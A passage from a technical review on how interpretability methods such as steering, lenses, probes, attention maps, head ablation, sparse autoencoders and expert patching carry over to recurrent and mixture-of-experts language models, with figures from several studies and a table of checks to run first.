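*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024; conference version 2025) tested three residual-stream methods on Mamba and RWKV, two families of recurrent models.

The first was steering, which pushes a model towards or away from a behaviour. The researchers took two-way multiple-choice questions and filled in the answer letter, once with the choice that shows the behaviour and once with the other choice. If h is the residual stream vector at that letter in a given layer, then

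steering vector = average h with the behaviour − average h without it

They multiplied this vector by a number between −3 and 3 and added it to the stream. Nothing in the recipe depends on attention.

Steering had only weak effects in both a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters and BTLM-3B, a transformer pretrained on the same dataset. It changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in the Mamba model and 0.2 in BTLM-3B. Sycophancy and refusal hardly changed in either model. Paulo and colleagues reported the best layer for each multiplier, so these figures somewhat overstate the effect at a typical layer. A 7-billion-parameter RWKV model responded less than Llama-2-7B did for some behaviours, but more consistently across layers. Those two models had different training data, so comparing them gives weaker evidence about the effect of architecture.

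Paulo and colleagues also applied the same subtraction to the recurrent state. Steering the state alone changed behaviour, but steering both the state and the stream had less effect than the sum of their separate effects. This would make sense if changing the stream already alters the state. In one demonstration, they took the state produced by "Use French", subtracted the state produced by "Write in English", and added half of the difference just before the model's response. RWKV then wrote its story in French. One addition was enough because the state carries it forward, whereas ordinary steering adds its vector at every token. A single story is weak evidence, but it fits Afendulev and colleagues' later finding that a hybrid's recurrent state carries the output language.

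The second method was the tuned lens. A simpler version, the logit lens, takes the vector h from an intermediate layer and applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to it, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. The tuned lens adds a trained correction for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = logit lens(Ah + b)

The tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens at every layer of the recurrent models, and it improved steadily with depth, as it does in transformers. The logit lens did much worse in Mamba's early layers than in RWKV's because of weight sharing, not recurrence. These Mamba models use the same matrix to encode input tokens and to produce logits, so the logit lens decodes an early vector as the token that has just come in.

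For the third method, the researchers fine-tuned models to answer wrongly whenever the prompt mentioned Bob and correctly when it mentioned Alice. They trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested whether the probes could identify the right answers to Bob's hard questions. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a probe ranks a true example above a false one, so guessing gets 0.5. A probe based on the difference between the average vectors for true and false examples scored 0.78 in Mamba and 0.75 in BTLM. On two of the eleven tasks, the probes were close to chance in both models, so recurrence can't be the reason for that failure either. One unsupervised probe scored only 0.54 in both models when it was trained on all the contexts together.

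Paulo and colleagues didn't test circuit methods. Other researchers have since traced facts, name identification and retrieval in Mamba, and trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on its residual stream. Jiang and Zhang also list an adaptation of relevance propagation, which assigns credit to input tokens, and a 2026 method by Mohan and colleagues that steers state-space models through a few directions in their activations.

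### What replaces an attention map

An attention map is a table of the weights Aₜₛ that a layer assigns between each token and each earlier one. A recurrent layer never computes this table, but researchers can calculate its implicit weights, as Endy and colleagues did in their knockout experiments on factual recall. Jiang and Zhang credit Ali and colleagues with this way of rewriting Mamba.

Gated DeltaNet is a harder case because every later write erases part of what the state holds. Expanding its update rule gives

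weight of token s at token t = βₛ (αₛ₊₁ ⋯ αₜ) kₛᵀ (I − βₛ₊₁ kₛ₊₁ kₛ₊₁ᵀ) ⋯ (I − βₜ kₜ kₜᵀ) qₜ

The weight therefore depends on every key written between s and t. In the earlier example with three stored values, the query (1, 0) returned 0.64 v₁ − 0.48 v₂ + 0.6 v₃, so the map's row for that query is 0.64, −0.48, 0.6.

Unlike softmax weights, which are positive and add up to 1, the weights in this example include a negative number and add up to 0.76, so they aren't shares of attention. Some methods therefore don't work on them. For example, Michalak and Abreu chose heads by their entropy, which requires the logarithm of each weight, and a negative weight has no real logarithm. A researcher could use absolute values instead, but two large weights with opposite signs may cancel and contribute almost nothing to the output.

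The map also leaves out the short convolution, so the entry for "Jordan" may include information that came from "Michael". Setting that entry to zero may therefore remove information from more than one token.

The gate that controls how strongly each token writes to Mamba's state is a substitute that takes less compute. It gives one number per token rather than one per pair of tokens, so it shows which tokens the model stores but not which later tokens use them.

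### What one head ablation means

In current models that use grouped-query attention (GQA), the step at which the researcher intervenes determines whether an ablation removes a query head or a KV head. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles images and text, has 28 query heads and 4 KV heads per layer, so each KV head serves seven query heads.

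| What the researcher sets to zero | What happens in this layer |
|---|---|
| The values of one KV head | Seven query heads output nothing |
| The keys of one KV head | Seven query heads spread their attention evenly over all the tokens they can see |
| The output of one query head, before the output matrix | One query head contributes nothing |
| One 28th of the layer's output, after the output matrix | Every head loses part of its contribution |

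The softmax explains the second row. When all the keys are zero, every match score is zero, so every token gets the same weight. The heads still output an average of the values, which may do more harm than outputting zero.

The method in the last row doesn't isolate a head, because the output matrix has already mixed the heads together. Suppose two heads produce the numbers a and b, and the output matrix turns them into a + b and a − b. Deleting the first result removes part of both heads' output. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared this method with ablation before the output matrix on a copying task. The two methods' estimates of each head's effect had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. A mistake in one line of code can therefore change where a function appears to be located, and that change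 could be mistaken for a difference between architectures.

Intervening on each query head's output before the output matrix avoids both problems. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) explains that the layer's output is a sum with one term per query head, so zeroing a head's output removes only that head's term. Patching also works at this point, and *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) patches there because patching the keys or values would affect a whole group of query heads. It also uses two controls that would suit any architecture. One copies the same heads' outputs from a prompt with the same rule but different tokens, and the other copies the outputs of an equal number of randomly chosen heads outside the circuit.

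Ablating a whole KV head is still a valid way to test how much depends on a shared component, but the resulting count of KV heads isn't comparable to a count of query heads.

### Replacing one write to a recurrent state

An ordinary SAE feature is a vector, while a token's update to a recurrent state is a matrix. In Gated DeltaNet, the new content is βₜ vₜ kₜᵀ. Each row of this matrix is a multiple of the key kₜ, so its rank is at most 1. For example, with v = (2, 1), k = (1, 3) and β = 1, the rows are (2, 6) and (1, 3). The layer would need at least two writes to produce a rank-2 matrix, such as the one with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1).

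*WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) describes an SAE whose features have the same shape as a write. Each feature must be the product of two vectors, a bᵀ, where a corresponds to the value and b to the key. The state is 128 by 128 in each Gated DeltaNet head that Young studied, so a feature takes 256 numbers. An ordinary SAE trained on the flattened state would need 16,384 numbers per feature, and each feature would usually mix many writes, so it couldn't substitute for a single one.

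The replacement test has four steps:

1. Find a position where the SAE activates a feature.
2. Remove the model's own write at that position.
3. Insert the feature, scaled by its activation, and let the model continue.
4. Measure how far the final next-token probabilities have moved from those of the unmodified model, using KL divergence, which is 0 when nothing has changed.

Young compared inserting the feature with deleting the write and with inserting a random rank-1 matrix. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, inserting the feature gave predictions closer to the original than deletion did at 92.4% of 4,851 positions. The positions came from one head in each of three layers.

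Doing better than deletion is an easy test to pass, though. In layer 9, the median divergence was 0.40 with the feature, 1.09 with deletion and 2.02 with the random matrix. In layer 1, it was 2.07 with the feature and 2.82 with deletion, so the replacement still changed the predictions a great deal. The large effect of single deletions is also hard to reconcile with another test on the same layer-9 head, in which deleting every write linked to a large group of features raised the average loss by only 0.005 bits per token.

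Results varied widely between models, and 50% is what chance would give:

| Model | Type of recurrent layer | Feature beats deletion | Positions tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Gated DeltaNet | 92.4% | 4,851 |
| Mamba-2-370M | Mamba-2 | 88.1% | 2,500 |
| DeltaNet-1.3B | DeltaNet | 48.3% | 395 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Gated DeltaNet | 48% | 600 |
| RWKV-7-1.5B | RWKV-7 | 45.3% | 6,591 |

The SAE for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model reconstructed the state more accurately than the small model's SAE, but its features were no better than deletion. An SAE can evidently describe a state well without finding the writes that produced it. In DeltaNet, a few features matched the direction of the model's writes almost perfectly, with a cosine similarity of 0.997, but the test still failed. Young explains that this model's state never decays, so it reflects the whole history, and the features match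 an average write instead of the current one.

The special training may not be necessary either, although the inserted matrix has to have rank 1. Young also trained an ordinary SAE on the flattened state and kept only the strongest rank-1 part of its reconstruction. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, inserting this part beat deletion at 91.36% of positions, compared with 91.25% for WriteSAE. In Mamba-2, WriteSAE was better, at 82.9% against 76.3% in an earlier run on fewer positions.

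Young also derived a formula for how a small write reaches a later token:

change in a token's logit ≈ G × (b · qₜ) × (a · u)

G is the decay since the write, qₜ is the query that reads the state, and u is the token's row in the output matrix. A write matters later if it hasn't faded, if a query matches its key part, and if its value part points towards the token. The formula explained 98% of the variation in one head of Qwen3.5-0.8B. Young describes it as having no fitted parameters, but according to the appendix, G was fitted numerically, which makes the 98% less impressive. When Young used the formula to choose new writes, it predicted the direction of the change correctly in 84.6% of 2,000 trials, but the predicted and actual sizes had a correlation of only 0.16.

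Larger edits could still change what the model wrote. Young put a chosen direction into three consecutive positions at three times the normal strength. Tokens the model had ranked between 100th and 1,000th then appeared in all 300 continuations, up from a third of them. Tokens ranked far lower never appeared. The same edit had no effect in Mamba-2 over 3,600 trials, and the formula failed there too.

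Young attributes the difference to Mamba-2's write rule, describing its update as diagonal rather than rank 1. But in Yang and colleagues' formulation, Mamba-2 also writes a rank-1 term, vₜ kₜᵀ, and differs from Gated DeltaNet by not erasing anything first. The rank of the write may therefore not explain the failure in Mamba-2.

### Patching a model that changes its route

In an MoE model, a patch can change which experts run in later layers. Suppose a router runs only the highest-scoring expert, and it scores expert A at 1.00 and expert B at 0.95. If a patch in an earlier layer raises B's score by 0.04, A still runs, but if it raises B's score by 0.06, B runs instead and the layer abruptly switches from computing A's function to computing B's.

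Expert switching is a serious problem for methods that estimate the effect of a patch instead of running it. Many attribution methods use gradients, which describe how the output responds to a tiny change. A tiny change rarely switches an expert, so the gradient doesn't include the jump in output that a switch can cause.

In *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma4-26B-A4B. At the last token of multiple-choice questions, they replaced an active expert with an inactive one in up to three layers. They compared the resulting change in the difference between two answers' logits with the change predicted from first and second derivatives, then repeated the test while forcing later layers to keep their original experts.

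| | Qwen3.6 | Gemma4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, later experts free to change | 0.0553 | 0.1215 |
| Prediction error, later experts fixed | 0.0002 | 0.0014 |
| Average size of the effect that remains when they are fixed | 91.2% | 92.8% |

Switching accounts for nearly all the prediction error but, on average, only a small part of the effect. Sampling the derivatives at 20 points instead of 5 hardly helped, because the jumps still fall between the sampled points.

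Xu and colleagues therefore estimate the switching separately, using the recorded outputs of experts that the model didn't choose. On Qwen, their method found 79% of the five most influential of 32 expert combinations, compared with 63% for the derivatives. The method currently takes more compute than running the edited model, so direct patching is still better for a small number of experts.

A researcher who runs the patch still has to decide whether to fix the routing. Fixed routing shows what a component contributes through the experts already selected, while free routing shows what would happen if the component actually changed, since the selection of experts could change too. Lu and colleagues, who traced facts to one expert in Qwen3, defined each expert's contribution under the observed routing, without substituting another expert or rescaling the other experts' weights. They say their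 results don't describe how the model would behave if the routing could change.

Integrated Gradients is an attribution method that adds up gradients along a path from a baseline input to the real one. Its scores should sum to the total change in the output between the two, but *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) found that they didn't in a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. Holding the routing fixed nearly removed the discrepancy in some MoE designs, but in others it stayed large.

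### SAEs and transcoders for experts

SAEs can also use the router's choices. In *The Router Already Knows*, Bistras and Johnson (2026) gave each of the 128 experts in one layer of Gemma 4 its own small SAE with 512 features. When the router picks eight experts, only their SAEs are available, and each activates up to four features.

This version explained 51.8% of the variance in the experts' outputs. A version with the same number of features, grouped by the router's ranking of the experts instead of by expert, explained 48.1%. When the researchers shuffled which SAE belonged to which expert for every text, the figure fell to 38.7%. Knowing which expert ran therefore helps, but part of the advantage may arise because each expert can write in at most 704 of the 2,816 dimensions, so its identity already narrows down the possible outputs. Bistras and Johnson haven't tested whether the features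 are interpretable or affect the model's behaviour.

A learned dictionary may be less necessary in an MoE model. Researchers trace circuits through a feed-forward layer using a transcoder, a network that imitates the layer with sparse features. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that many of these features are copies of single neurons, with nearly the same input and output directions. In the late layers of the dense models they studied, these copies made up about half of all feature activity.

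MoE layers have so many neurons that a transcoder has little to add. One layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 131,584 neurons, while a typical transcoder for a model of its size would have 262,144 features. The transcoder that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained on one of these layers copied only about a quarter of the neurons. They expect transcoders to offer no meaningful advantage unless features overwhelmingly outnumber neurons. They also looked for neurons that respond to particular two-word phrases, and found one for 20% of the phrases in Gemma 4's MoE version but for almost none in dense models. This supports the view of Herbst and colleagues that experts contain some unusually clean neurons.

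Circuit tracing through experts is at an earlier stage. Shabalin and Piotrowski built attribution graphs, which estimate how much each neuron influences the output, for 23 short prompts in the same Gemma model. Within a layer, one or two of the routed experts usually accounted for most of the routed experts' influence. But in most layers the shared expert, which runs on every token, had more influence than the routed experts, and in the last few layers the graphs contained no routed neurons at all. The researchers can't yet tell whether the routed experts matter little there or the method underestimates their influence.

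### When the labelled heads are not the whole circuit

A method can run correctly on a new architecture and still give a misleading location for a function. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang) tests the common shortcut of measuring which units respond most to something and treating those units as the circuit.

Mamba's counterpart to the attention sink is called the state sink. The gate that controls writing to the state opens unusually wide at boundary tokens, such as line breaks and the marker for the start of a text. The probe used to study this relied on a fixed threshold rather than a trained classifier. It selected units whose average gate activity was at least 0.5 higher on the start marker than on ordinary tokens, and excluded any that passed the same threshold for line breaks, punctuation or whitespace. The units were single channels in Mamba-1 and heads in Mamba-2, where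 all the channels in a head share a gate.

Next, they silenced the selected units and compared the loss on the first eight tokens after the start marker with the loss from silencing the same number of random units. In Mamba-1, silencing the selected channels raised the loss by 3.76 nats more than silencing random ones in the 130-million-parameter model, and by 2.13 nats more in the 2.8-billion-parameter model. A rise of 1 nat makes the correct token about 2.7 times less likely. In Mamba-2, silencing the selected heads raised the loss by 1.12 nats at 1.3 billion parameters and 1.84 nats at 2.7 billion. So the labels identified units that matter in both designs.

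To check whether the labels had identified all of these heads, Jiang and Zhang made a second set of the same size for Mamba-2 from the most active heads. The two sets shared only 13 of 254 heads in the larger model and 11 of 251 in the smaller one. The table shows the extra loss, in nats, from silencing each set instead of random heads, with the shared heads included and excluded.

| Model and tokens scored | First set | Second set | First set without shared heads | Second set without shared heads |
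|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, after the start marker | 0.81 | 3.22 | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| 1.3B, line breaks | 1.76 | 8.24 | −1.29 | 3.53 |
| 2.7B, after the start marker | 1.70 | 2.40 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7B, line breaks | 6.79 | 7.34 | 6.58 | 1.68 |

(The first set's figures differ a little from those above because this test calculated them in a slightly different way.)

The second set does at least as much damage as the first in every row, so the original probe missed important heads. But the last row is the only one where both sets still have an effect without the heads they share. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the first set's effect comes entirely from 11 shared heads, and its other 240 have less effect than random ones.

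Mamba-2 may have one circuit for this job, with each probe finding part of it. These results fit that reading at least as well as the one the title might suggest, that Mamba-2 has two alternative circuits. Removing either set does a lot of harm. If the two sets were full substitutes for each other, like the redundant pair in the earlier toy example, removing either one would do little.

The gate activity that the probe reads was also a poor guide to how the heads have their effect. Changing the gate's input in the selected Mamba-2 heads changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while silencing the same heads' output changed it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. In Mamba-1, on the tokens after the start marker, changing the gate had almost as large an effect as silencing the output. This difference between the models arises partly because the Mamba-1 intervention set the whole gate to zero, while the Mamba-2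 intervention left a learned constant in place.

Labels and effects agree better in Mamba-1, but not always. Jiang and Zhang tested whether the largest model of each type could find a planted fact in a 1,024-token text. Silencing the selected units reduced each model's success from 30 out of 30 to zero, while silencing random units did no harm. They then silenced a different set of units with equally strong gate activity. Mamba-2 still succeeded every time, but Mamba-1 failed every time, so for this task the second set mattered just as much in Mamba-1 as the first.

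Jiang and Zhang suspect that Mamba-2's shared gates cause the mismatch. When they randomly grouped Mamba-1's channels into units as coarse as Mamba-2's heads, the probe still selected about 30% of the units, compared with 5% in Mamba-2, so coarser units alone don't explain the difference. Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 also differ in head size, state size and training data. The only transformer they compared was Pythia, and a GQA model would better test whether sharing is the cause.

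One recommended check is to select units with a second, different probe and then ablate the units that only one of the two probes selected. This takes two extra ablation runs. Zeng and colleagues' results on removal and transplant are a reason to add a patching test.

### A first check for each method

| Method | What transfers | What researchers must redefine | Check to run first |
|---|---|---|---|
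| Steering vectors | The recipe, in any model with a residual stream | Nothing for the stream; the state needs its own vector | Choose the layer on one set of questions and measure the effect on another |
| Logit and tuned lens | Both, because every layer adds to the stream | Nothing | See whether the model uses one matrix for input and output tokens |
| Probes | Training and testing on the stream | The unit, if the probe reads gates, states or experts | Test in a context where the model's output is wrong |
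| Attention maps and knockout | The idea of a weight between two tokens | The weight, which can be negative in a recurrent layer | Find out how much information passes through the convolution |
| Head ablation and patching | Both, on each query head's output | "Head", as either a query head or a KV head | Confirm that the other heads' outputs in that layer stay the same |
| SAEs | SAEs on the residual stream | Features for a recurrent state, which need the shape of a write | See whether a feature replaces a write better than deletion does, in the same model and layer |
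| Patching and attribution in MoE models | Direct patching | Whether later layers may choose new experts | Run the patch with routing free and with routing fixed |
| Transcoders | Training on the layer's input and output | The baseline, which should be the experts' own neurons | Count how many features copy a single neuron |
| Circuits labelled by a probe | Ranking units by their activity | The unit, if several channels share a gate | Use a second probe and ablate the units on which the two disagree |
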